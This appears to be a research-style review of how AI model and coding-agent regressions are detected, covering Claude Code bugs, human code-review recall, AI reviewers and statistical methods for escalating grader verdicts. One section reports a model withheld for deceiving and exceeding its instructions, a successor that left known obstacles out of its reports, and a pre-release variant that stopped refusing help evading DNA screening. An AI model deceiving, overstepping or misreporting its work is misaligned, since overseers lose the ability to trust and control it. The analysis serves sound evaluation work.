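The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the agent can refer back to why it made each edit. The change was supposed to delete the old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The agent continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw repetition and odd choices of tools, and Anthropic thinks the bug also used up their allowances faster.

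This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, and Anthropic's own staff using the product. A test could expose it only by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing for several turns. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10, fifteen days after its release.

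The third change came out with Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. To make the agent less wordy, Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

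A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, both versions solve 70% of them on average, and their results are independent. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least three percentage points in about 30% of comparisons. Detecting a real three-point drop 80% of the time would take about 3,700 tasks per version. Running many tests also raises the risk of a false alarm, but this drop is more credible because it appeared in both models.

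In both Anthropic reports, users noticed the problem first, their complaints looked like normal variation, and the company's tests at first failed to reproduce the problem. The remedies of 2025 covered the servers that run the models, and in 2026 Anthropic could confirm immediately that the servers were working properly. The new faults were in the program and instructions built around the models, so they don't show that the earlier remedies had failed.

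Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests, separately for each model, whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. For any change that might make a model less intelligent, it promised a longer trial period and a gradual release. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get. It credited the fixes to users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

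### Running the AI reviewer again

During the investigation, Anthropic ran its AI review tool, Code Review, on the pull requests behind the March 26 bug. With access to all the repositories it needed, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The extra repositories probably mattered because the bug involved the part of Claude Code that manages the conversation, the interface it uses to call the model, and the model's reasoning feature. A reviewer who sees only one of these might find nothing wrong. Anthropic responded by letting Code Review read additional repositories. But it doesn't report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from more context and how much from a better model.

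This is one of the few published cases in which an AI reviewer found a bug that human reviewers are known to have missed in the same change. But it is only one bug, and the people who set up the test already knew which pull requests were faulty and which repositories were relevant. Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran each model. If it ran each one once, luck could easily explain why only one succeeded. It also doesn't report how many false alarms there were, and more context might raise or lower that number. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug shipped, so the result mainly concerns what such a tool might catch in future.

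### A release that alignment tests stopped

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

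The decision was based on a comparison between GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse on two evaluations, one testing whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other whether it reported its own actions truthfully.

Little is public about how OpenAI scored these evaluations, including whether people or an automated grader judged the answers. People do seem to have influenced the decision, which Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. So people decided that the evidence from the tests was serious enough to act on, though Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objects to a private company making that decision.

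The outcome fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o incident. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block a release, but in 2026 poor results on deception helped to stop one. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two other models, had separate sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and cases that users had flagged.

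Outsiders can't check whether the decision not to release the model was right, because users never had the chance to find its faults. The public record would look the same if the evaluations had exaggerated the problem.

Developers also sometimes release a model despite finding a regression. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its safety report, in which OpenAI states that the new models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI must have considered the new fault tolerable, perhaps because it was smaller.

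### A lost refusal that outside testers caught

GPT-6.2 Astra also provides a rare public example of a regression that a company fixed before release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent group that studies biological risks, includes a test of whether the model would help someone get around the safety screening of synthetic DNA orders.

The model behind ChatGPT may refuse such requests, and separate filters may block them. With the filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

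SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI sent it updated versions on November 6, and the one without filters again refused every request. OpenAI released the model eleven days later.

With the filters on, every variant refused every request, so a test of the finished product would have found no difference between the old and new versions. The regression still mattered because attackers can sometimes get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. The display change in Claude Code similarly hid a fault that was still there.

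The result also needed interpretation because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. A program that counts refusals would treat this as a failure to refuse, but a lenient reader might call the answer safe. SecureBio concluded that the substitution could reduce the direct risk, but that a person could still apply the advice to a dangerous sequence.

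### Where the checks failed

The table sorts the changes that reached users. For the Claude servers it includes only the routing fault.

| Change | Days until reversed or fixed | What the checks found | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 4 | Good scores, a popular trial, uneasy testers | No test for sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled the testers |
| Claude routing fault | 30 | Nothing | Tests were too insensitive |
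| Claude Code, less reasoning | 34 | Slightly worse results, shorter waits | Anthropic accepted the loss |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 15 | Nothing | It appeared only in resumed sessions, and human reviewers missed it |
| Claude Code, word limits | 4 | Nothing | The first set of tests was too narrow |

The most common problem was a missing or inadequate test, and a classifier can help with that only if the inputs tested expose the difference between the old and new versions. Model diffing might have found the sycophancy even if nobody had thought to look for it, because the new tone probably affected many answers. It would have been less likely to find the deleted reasoning, because prompts that each start a new conversation never leave a session idle.

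In two of the five cases, the company saw a warning before release and went ahead. A more accurate classifier would have given OpenAI another reason to hesitate, but OpenAI would still have had to weigh it against a successful trial. Anthropic had already found, accurately, that less reasoning made the agent slightly worse, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

Both human and automated reviewers missed the bug that deleted the reasoning. Several people had read the code, but Anthropic doesn't report how many or how long they spent on it. In the GPT-4o case, the human testers came closer than the automated tests to identifying the problem, though they couldn't name it.

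How long a fault lasted depended partly on luck. Anthropic withdrew the word limits after four days, but it was already investigating complaints about the other two changes. Without that investigation, a 3% drop might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Users reported the problem with Claude because a forgetful coding agent gets in the way of their work. They are less dependable at reporting regressions they find pleasant. The people in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic model, and their approval persuaded the company to release it.

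## How well human reviewers do the same work

To replace a human reviewer, a classifier has to do at least as well as the reviewer would. The labelled code studies can't show how well reviewers do. Developers had already merged the regressions that Testora reported and those in ORION's benchmark, so any reviewers of those changes had missed them. Human recall on such a set is zero because of how the researchers chose the cases. Experiments that plant faults in code and count the faults people find give a fairer figure.

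### About half of the planted faults

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. The reviewers weren't told that the change contained two bugs. One denied some customers a 10% discount that the documentation promised them. The other, a missing `break` statement, doubled the cost of shipping to the United Kingdom.

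Fifty-two participants found the discount bug and 50 found the shipping bug. Only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. Those who found one bug were no more likely to find the other, so the misses don't come from a small group of careless participants. The researchers excluded anyone who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task, so the detection rate among everyone who tried would have been lower.

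*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for 29 developers, who reviewed small programs containing one to seven planted issues each. Developers working without AI found a median of 50% of the issues, although they could run the programs and their tests. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain without making its output wrong, so they are a loose stand-in for regressions.

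Half is therefore a rough figure. The participants in both experiments did not know the code, which probably made the faults harder to find. But the code was short, and people may take more care than usual when they know researchers are watching. The earlier cost calculation assumed that a reviewer catches half of all regressions, which raised the acceptable risk of an unread case from 0.2% to 0.4%. These experiments make that assumption look reasonable.

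Detection also depends on what reviewers are looking for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers reviewed code with a common security flaw, and those who missed it were warned and asked to look again. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that developers often missed the flaw at first, but many more could identify it after the warning. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found in an experiment with 150 participants that asking reviewers to focus on security raised the detection of vulnerabilities eightfold. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

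A reviewer who misses a regression may therefore still be able to recognise it when it is pointed out. This favours tools that tell people which behaviour has changed, and is consistent with how quickly Meta's engineers dismissed false alarms when someone described the change to them.

### Larger changes get thinner attention

In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, half of the participants saw the file with the discount bug first and the other half saw it last. The first group found the bug more often (61% against 36%). The difference for the shipping bug was smaller (52% against 43%) and could be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last file for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of participants thought the position of the discount bug had not affected them.

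That happened with only five files, none longer than 63 lines. For larger changes, the evidence comes from project records. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests in *Does Order Matter?* and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a given file getting a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from ten files to twenty would cut the odds by 60%, so a file with a 20% chance of a comment in the smaller pull request would have about a 9% chance in the larger one.

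Fewer comments per file does not necessarily mean fewer regressions caught. Rahman and colleagues found that files were least likely to be involved in a later bug fix when the pull request contained around ten files, and more likely when it was very small or very large. Involvement in a later fix is a crude measure of what reviewers missed, though. Even among files listed first, 57% counted as involved, so the measure probably also reflects how often developers edit a file.

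Reviewers also seem to miss security flaws more often in larger changes. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarises a study of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, that compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers did worse when a change touched more directories. The two totals don't give a detection rate, because researchers assembled the dataset to compare the two groups.

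### How often reviewers agree

If half of all reviewers find a bug, two reviewers picked at random will agree on whether to report it only half the time (0.5² + 0.5²). The outcome of a single review therefore depends heavily on who does it, so asking a second person is useful.

In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) looked for the same inconsistency in one open-source team. AI agents turned twelve reviewers' past comments into 57 checks and applied them to about 500 recent pull requests, 92% of which had exactly one human reviewer. Each reviewer had raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the pull requests they reviewed, with a median of about 20%. In 65 cases, a reviewer flagged a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another.

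Agents identified these "problems", and the ones reviewers missed seldom turned out to matter. Cate had an agent trace 345 of them forward and found that a later bug fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for comparable new code. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most, so some faults may not have surfaced yet. Still, a reviewer who ignores most of what a checklist would flag may be catching a much larger share of the regressions.

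Reviewers also differ over how serious a fault is. Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate issues from 1 (need not be fixed) to 3 (must be fixed before approval). Their weighted kappa was only 0.32, although they gave opposite ratings in just 5% of cases.

Irrelevant information can shift a reviewer's judgement, much as length and position shift a grader's. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Engineers rated the code lower on quality, readability and security when the label said its author was junior. The effect was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations, and the number of comments didn't change. A label disclosing that the author had used AI had no detectable effect. After noticing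 that some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

People comparing the outputs of AI models also agree with each other only moderately, as the two researchers did in the test by Pope and colleagues. That test did not measure how many people notice a regression planted in a chatbot, so it provides no human recall figure to compare with the 50% for code. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the sycophantic GPT-4o but did not name the problem, which suggests that even experienced people may detect regressions only partially.

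### Working with AI advice

Tufano and colleagues also tested people working with a model. Some developers started from a review written by GPT-4. Others received a review that listed every planted issue and were told that an AI had written it.

| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | Average time | Different lines commented on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% | 42 minutes | 484 |
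| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes | 371 |
| Review listing every issue | 100% | 57 minutes | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers given these reviews did no better than developers working alone. They should have found about 71% of the issues if they had searched as thoroughly as those working alone and had missed issues independently of GPT-4. But they kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and mostly stayed near the lines those comments covered, so they found few of the issues GPT-4 had missed. They did report more low-severity issues.

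Each group had only 24 reviews, so the results are compatible with GPT-4's help either halving or doubling the odds of finding an issue, and the differences in time could be chance. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. The last row suggests that a better model would help, because developers accepted nearly all the correct comments they received. But if people mainly pass on what the model found, they will add little to its recall.

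Nobody in that experiment was told that faulty code was harmless. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. An assertion is a line of code that specifies a condition a function's result must meet, so it can be used to test whether the result is correct. The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, saw working functions with assertions written by older OpenAI models and judged whether each assertion was correct.

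Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. As classifiers of faulty assertions, they had a recall of 49%, a false-alarm rate of 26% and a Youden's J of only 0.23. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common. Its incorrect assertion failed when the first list contained a repeated element, and only 10% of participants noticed.

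Comments describing what an assertion checked did not improve participants' accuracy overall. Accuracy was lowest when the comment left out part of what the assertion checked. Participants judged 54% of those cases correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment, though that difference could be chance. They were also significantly more confident. Language-model classifiers usually explain their verdicts, and a plausible but incomplete explanation could make a wrong "harmless" label harder for reviewers to reject.

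Reviewers may rely more on AI agents as they see more of their work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with these pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical size of the pull requests stayed the same, and approval of human-written ones fell over the same period. This looks like declining scrutiny, but reviewers might also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would justify more approvals. The study counted approvals and comments, not the bugs that reviewers missed.

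Developers' own accounts support this. In a survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99% said they had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Nearly every programmer has probably accepted such code from a colleague too, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. Respondents who read more carefully reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53), which is a more useful result.

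*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which some reviewers saw patches that an AI had written in response to their comments. Their reviews took longer, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the patches. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens but left them visible to the code's authors. People can evidently remain careful with AI output, but checking it takes time that the tool was supposed to save.

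None of these experiments varied how often the AI raised a false alarm, so they provide little evidence about alarm fatigue, in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. Their sessions of about an hour were also too short for it to develop. False alarms seemed to cause little annoyance in Meta's trial of catching tests, but that trial involved messages to only 41 engineers. Alarm fatigue would lower the recall of the whole process even if the classifier stayed the same. If a classifier flags 60% of regressions and reviewers with alarm fatigue dismiss a quarter of those flags, the process catches 45%.

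### More code for the same reviewers

The experiments gave people a short piece of code and time to read it. Reviewers' conditions at work are getting worse than that. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per change merged by a person grew by 106% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%, and coding agents were responsible for more than 80% of that increase.

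If both figures describe the same kind of change, each developer now produces about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51). Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, but they don't give the numbers. They also report that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. They wrote the paper to present a system that automates part of this review, but the growth figures come from Meta's records and don't depend on how well that system works.

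Other companies report similar pressure. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say ...*). CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. It sells the AI reviewer whose comments developers mostly rejected in the study described earlier, so it benefits if companies see human review as a bottleneck.

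| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code | 82% |
| Pull requests have grown | 67% |
| Reviewers understand the intent of a change but not every detail | 58% |
| AI agents review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-written changes as well as human-written ones | 26% |
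| The organisation tracks defects that reach production | 22% |

The 47% and the 82% must overlap, so in many organisations both an agent and a person look at the code. The survey therefore doesn't show that half of the industry has handed review over to AI. Human review is also common in a separate survey of 500 engineering leaders, reported in *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Of those leaders, 57% still require a person to review every line of AI-written code, and 29% say they spend more time on review than before.

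The last row of the table may matter most when deciding whether to replace reviewers. An organisation that doesn't count the defects reaching production can't tell how many regressions its reviewers miss, or whether a classifier would miss more.

AI review tools don't necessarily reduce the pressure on human reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close. AI-written code can also need more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code.

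Some of the difficulty of reviewing code predates AI. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of a change. A missing description makes review harder for both people and classifiers, because both use it to work out what the author intended.

### Do people and models miss the same things?

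Whether a classifier can replace human reviewers depends on which regressions each catches, as well as how many. If people miss half of the faults in a short review, and more under pressure, a classifier with 60% recall may catch more than they do. But if it catches different ones, it works better as an addition, because removing either the classifier or the reviewers would let through regressions that the process now stops.

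Comparing human reviewers with a model requires sorting known regressions into four groups: those caught by both, only by the person, only by the model, and by neither. Most available data cover only two of these groups, because researchers started with a list of either problems people had missed or problems they had raised.

| Starting list | Reviewer | Share the AI also found |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel bugs that people missed | Sashiko | 53% |
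| People's comments on code quality | ChatGPT | 10% |
| People's concerns about instruction files for coding agents | Three AI reviewers | 1.3–3.9% |

The second row comes from *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), which compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT also raised many issues the reviewers had not mentioned, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

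For the third row, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines changes to text files containing a project's instructions for coding agents. Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code each had access to the full repository but rarely raised the same concerns as people, who often asked whether an instruction was true, necessary or still up to date. However, more than 70% of such changes had received no substantive review from anyone.

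The people's lists contain many requests about style, completeness or necessity, whereas Sashiko's list contains only real bugs. The rows may therefore differ more than the regressions that people and models catch. A model could ignore nearly all of those requests and still catch most of the regressions that people catch. The people's lists also leave out the problems that people missed, so they can't show that people are better reviewers overall.

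Cate's data include reviews by both people and bots on the same pull requests. On problems that required judgement, such as errors in handling simultaneous tasks, people alone raised 43%, and people and bots together raised 75%, so the bots added at least 32 percentage points. The agents could see the old reviews when they decided what counted as a problem, which probably inflates both figures.

Findings from scientific peer review are similar, though reviewing a paper is rather different from checking code. *PRISM* (2026) describes one paper in which four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws and a language model also found 14, with almost no overlap. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people focused on broader judgements, while the AI systems listed more technical problems.

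The earlier cost example, with 50 regressions among 1,000 differences, shows how much the overlap matters. The table uses the same prices ($10 per review and $5,000 per missed regression) and the same classifier, which flags 105 differences, including 30 regressions. Unlike the earlier example, it is based on the assumption that people find only half of the regressions on their own. A further assumption is that people who read everything and also see the flags recognise every flagged regression.

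| Process | Regressions caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything, without a classifier | 25 | $135,000 |
| People read only flagged cases and recognise every regression | 30 | $101,000 |
| People read only flagged cases and recognise half of the regressions | 15 | $176,000 |
| People read everything and see the flags, but alone would find only regressions that the classifier flags | 30 | $110,000 |
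| The same, with independent misses | 40 | $60,000 |
| The same, with as little overlap as possible | 50 | $10,000 |

With perfect reviewers, reading only the flagged cases cost far more than reading everything. If reviewers miss half of the regressions when they read everything, reading only the flagged cases costs less, provided that they recognise at least 77% of the flagged regressions. The security experiments suggest that a specific warning helps reviewers recognise problems, but the trouble people had with incorrect assertions suggests that they may not reach 77%.

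Using both the classifier and human reviewers costs least if they miss regressions independently of each other. In that case, no longer having people read every case would add about $41,000 to the total cost. If the classifier already flags everything people would find, having them read the other 895 cases wastes money. Even people who would have found different regressions on their own can end up repeating the classifier's findings if they see its flags first, as developers did when they started from GPT-4's review and looked mainly at the places it had flagged.

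## Ways of dividing the work between classifier and reviewer

Reviewers catch the most regressions when they read every change and also see a classifier's flags, but this saves no reading. A team that is short of reviewers can use a classifier to speed up each review, order changes for review, dismiss the safest ones unread, or accept some changes with no reviewer. Researchers have tested all of these arrangements, though often on tasks that only resemble regression review.

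### Faster reviews and a better order

Most warnings from static analysers, which check code without running it, are false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models on such warnings at a company. The best method judged 93–94% of them correctly, and its explanations cut the average time people took to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3. The paper suggests that the method could replace one round of review where a company has several. Some of the time saved may come from people checking less thoroughly, since developers readily accept plausible but incorrect assertions.

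Faster reviews also leave less reason to skip them. If a review costs $3 instead of $10 and a missed regression still costs $5,000, skipping the review saves money only when the chance of a regression is below 0.06%, down from 0.2%.

To rank changes, Meta uses a machine-learning model called Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident in production. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be six times as likely as the average change to cause an incident, so reviewers with little time should start with them. But the other 90% would still contain 40% of the harmful changes.

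### What unread dismissals can cost

Meta's engineers cut their reading by about 70% by discarding low-scoring candidates, but they couldn't show how many bugs they lost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss on 200 static-analysis warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Filters in which GPT-5.5 made the final decision dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. At the prices used here, missing 11 bugs would cost $55,000, while reading all 200 warnings would cost $2,000.

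Confirming a bug takes one input that triggers it, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every such input. In one driver, the code checks that a user-supplied number is at most 16 before using it to limit a loop. The check looks sufficient but isn't, and both an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the warning. The number has 64 bits, and the program copies it into a 32-bit variable after the check. A certain large negative number passes the check, becomes 17 when copied, and makes the program write past the end of a list.

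EVIDENT, a system proposed by Li, Zhou and colleagues, relies on a conventional analyser rather than the language model to decide whether a warning can be dismissed. The model writes a small program around the suspicious code, and the analyser checks every value the input could take. EVIDENT also checks the small program, because the model could hide the bug by assuming that the input lies between 0 and 16. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the analyser rules out the error.

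With four different models, EVIDENT dismissed 49–64% of the false alarms and none of the 40 bugs, although that result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 7%. With GPT-5.5, it was 2 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the filters because it kept more false alarms. The method works only on errors that a program can define, such as writing past the end of a list. It couldn't have confirmed or dismissed the SciPy entropy change unless someone had first defined the correct entropy.

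Losses on this scale aren't inevitable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites industrial systems in which a language model removed most false alarms while recall stayed high, but warns that general coding agents may suppress real vulnerabilities.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

With selective escalation, a team accepts a verdict only when the model is confident and passes on the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to set the limit for graders that choose the better of two answers:

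1. Estimate the grader's confidence. Models overstate it when asked directly, so Jung and colleagues prompt the grader up to five times, each time with example choices from a different person, and average the probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on one dataset, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 percentage points to 9.5.
2. Have people label a few hundred cases, and run the grader on them.
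3. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Count how often the grader disagrees with people on the cases above it, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the rate the team will tolerate.
4. In use, accept verdicts above the threshold and escalate the others.

If λ is the threshold and α the tolerated rate of disagreement, the procedure guarantees that

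P(grader agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee can fail if the labelled sample happens to be unusually easy. Jung and colleagues cap the chance of failure at 10%.

Suppose a team tolerates 10% disagreement. At one threshold, 200 labelled cases qualify and the grader gets 10 wrong. The observed rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 7.6%, so the team tries a lower threshold. At that threshold, 300 cases qualify and the grader gets 24 wrong. The observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 10.4%, so the team returns to the previous threshold.

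Jung and colleagues repeated their experiments with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Task | Target agreement | Share of cases judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The upper limit matters. When they chose GPT-4's threshold for summaries from the observed rate alone, only 47.5% of splits met the target.

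At the 90% target, the graders left 44% of the comparisons undecided. Those cases are harder for people too. On chatbot answers, an average of 82% of people chose the majority answer in the cases the graders left undecided, compared with 90% in the cases the graders judged. Jung and colleagues passed comparisons from cheap models to stronger ones, but didn't have people review those that no model decided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before the grader abstains, but it doesn't implement human review either. The results therefore cover only the models' share of the work.

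When regressions are rare, a team should set the threshold on "harmless" labels alone and limit the share of regressions among them. At the prices given earlier, that limit is 0.2%, not 10%. Overall agreement is the wrong target because a classifier could meet it by labeling everything harmless.

### When the mix of changes shifts

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose the confident verdicts are wrong for 2% of clean-up changes and 20% of new features. If 80% of changes are clean-up, the average error is 5.6%, which is within a 10% limit. If the team then starts a big project and half of the changes become new features, the average rises to 11%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The team couldn't detect this rise from the classifier's output.

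Separate thresholds for each kind of change would prevent this failure. The classifier would probably have to send most new features to human reviewers, so the project would create more work for them instead of more errors. But the team has to know which kinds of change matter and label enough cases of each.

Jung and colleagues did test one shift by setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The threshold still met the target in more than 90% of splits, with slightly fewer cases judged. This is encouraging for updates to AI models, but all the answers came from the same collection of conversations. A change of model can matter much more, as Fiedler found with Gemma and Qwen. According to *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), other recent work found that such guarantees fail under a shift unless someone verifies them again.

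*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that after a change of task, a grader can still rank answers correctly even though its probabilities have become unusable. A team can then keep reading the most suspicious cases first, but the old threshold may no longer work, so the team shouldn't dismiss any case unread until it has set a new one.

Confidence can also be a poor guide from the start. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that Jung and colleagues assume more confident verdicts are more often right, which doesn't always hold. Its method trains a separate model to estimate confidence and meets the target level of agreement more often.

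### When a grader may stand in for a human labeller

All these methods use up human labels, so a team may want a grader to supply some of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for whether it may. At least three people and the grader label the same 50 to 100 items. The tester then sets aside one person's labels and compares that person with the grader. Here *g* is the share of items on which the grader matches the remaining people at least as well as the absent person does, and *h* is the share on which the absent person does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both. The grader beats that person if the data show with statistical significance that

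*g* > *h* − ε

The allowance ε reflects the grader's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are casual online workers. The tester repeats the comparison for each person, and the grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six GPT-4o-generation models passed with at least one prompt. No model passed on the tenth, which consists of comparisons between chatbot answers and is the closest of the ten to comparing two versions of an AI model.

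When regressions are rare, the basic test can pass a grader that misses all of them. Suppose 5% of cases are regressions, and each reviewer catches half of them and raises no false alarms. A grader that labels everything harmless would differ from any one reviewer on only 2.5% of items, which is far less than ε, so it would pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest weighting the items so that each label counts equally. But if 5 of 100 items are regressions, the weighted test has an effective sample size of only about 19, so a team should add known regressions to the test set.

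*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the grader's, and measures how much agreement falls, using a score that corrects for chance as kappa does. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original level. In the example above, replacing one of three reviewers with the grader that never flags anything would lower agreement from about 0.49 to 0.24. That is more than the allowed fall of 0.05, so with enough items this grader would fail.

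Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as graders on up to 20 datasets. The graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 if each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and no model passed on the other four. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Its verdicts were sensible on an image dataset with known answers. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

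Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgement for a grader to match. Both tests also treat people's shared judgement as correct, so if every reviewer overlooks a regression and the grader flags it, the flag counts against the grader. A pass justifies replacing one of several labellers with the grader, but not replacing all of them.

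### Auditing the dismissed cases

Suppose a classifier dismisses 7,000 differences. A reviewer rereads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no regression. If the share of regressions among the dismissals is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%

The team can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the classifier's 7,000 dismissals are regressions, but that allows for up to about 70 missed regressions. If the classifier caught 105 others, its recall could be as low as about 60%.

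| Dismissals reread | Regressions found | Upper limit | Possible misses among 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 70 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 110 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.2% | 14 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 7 |

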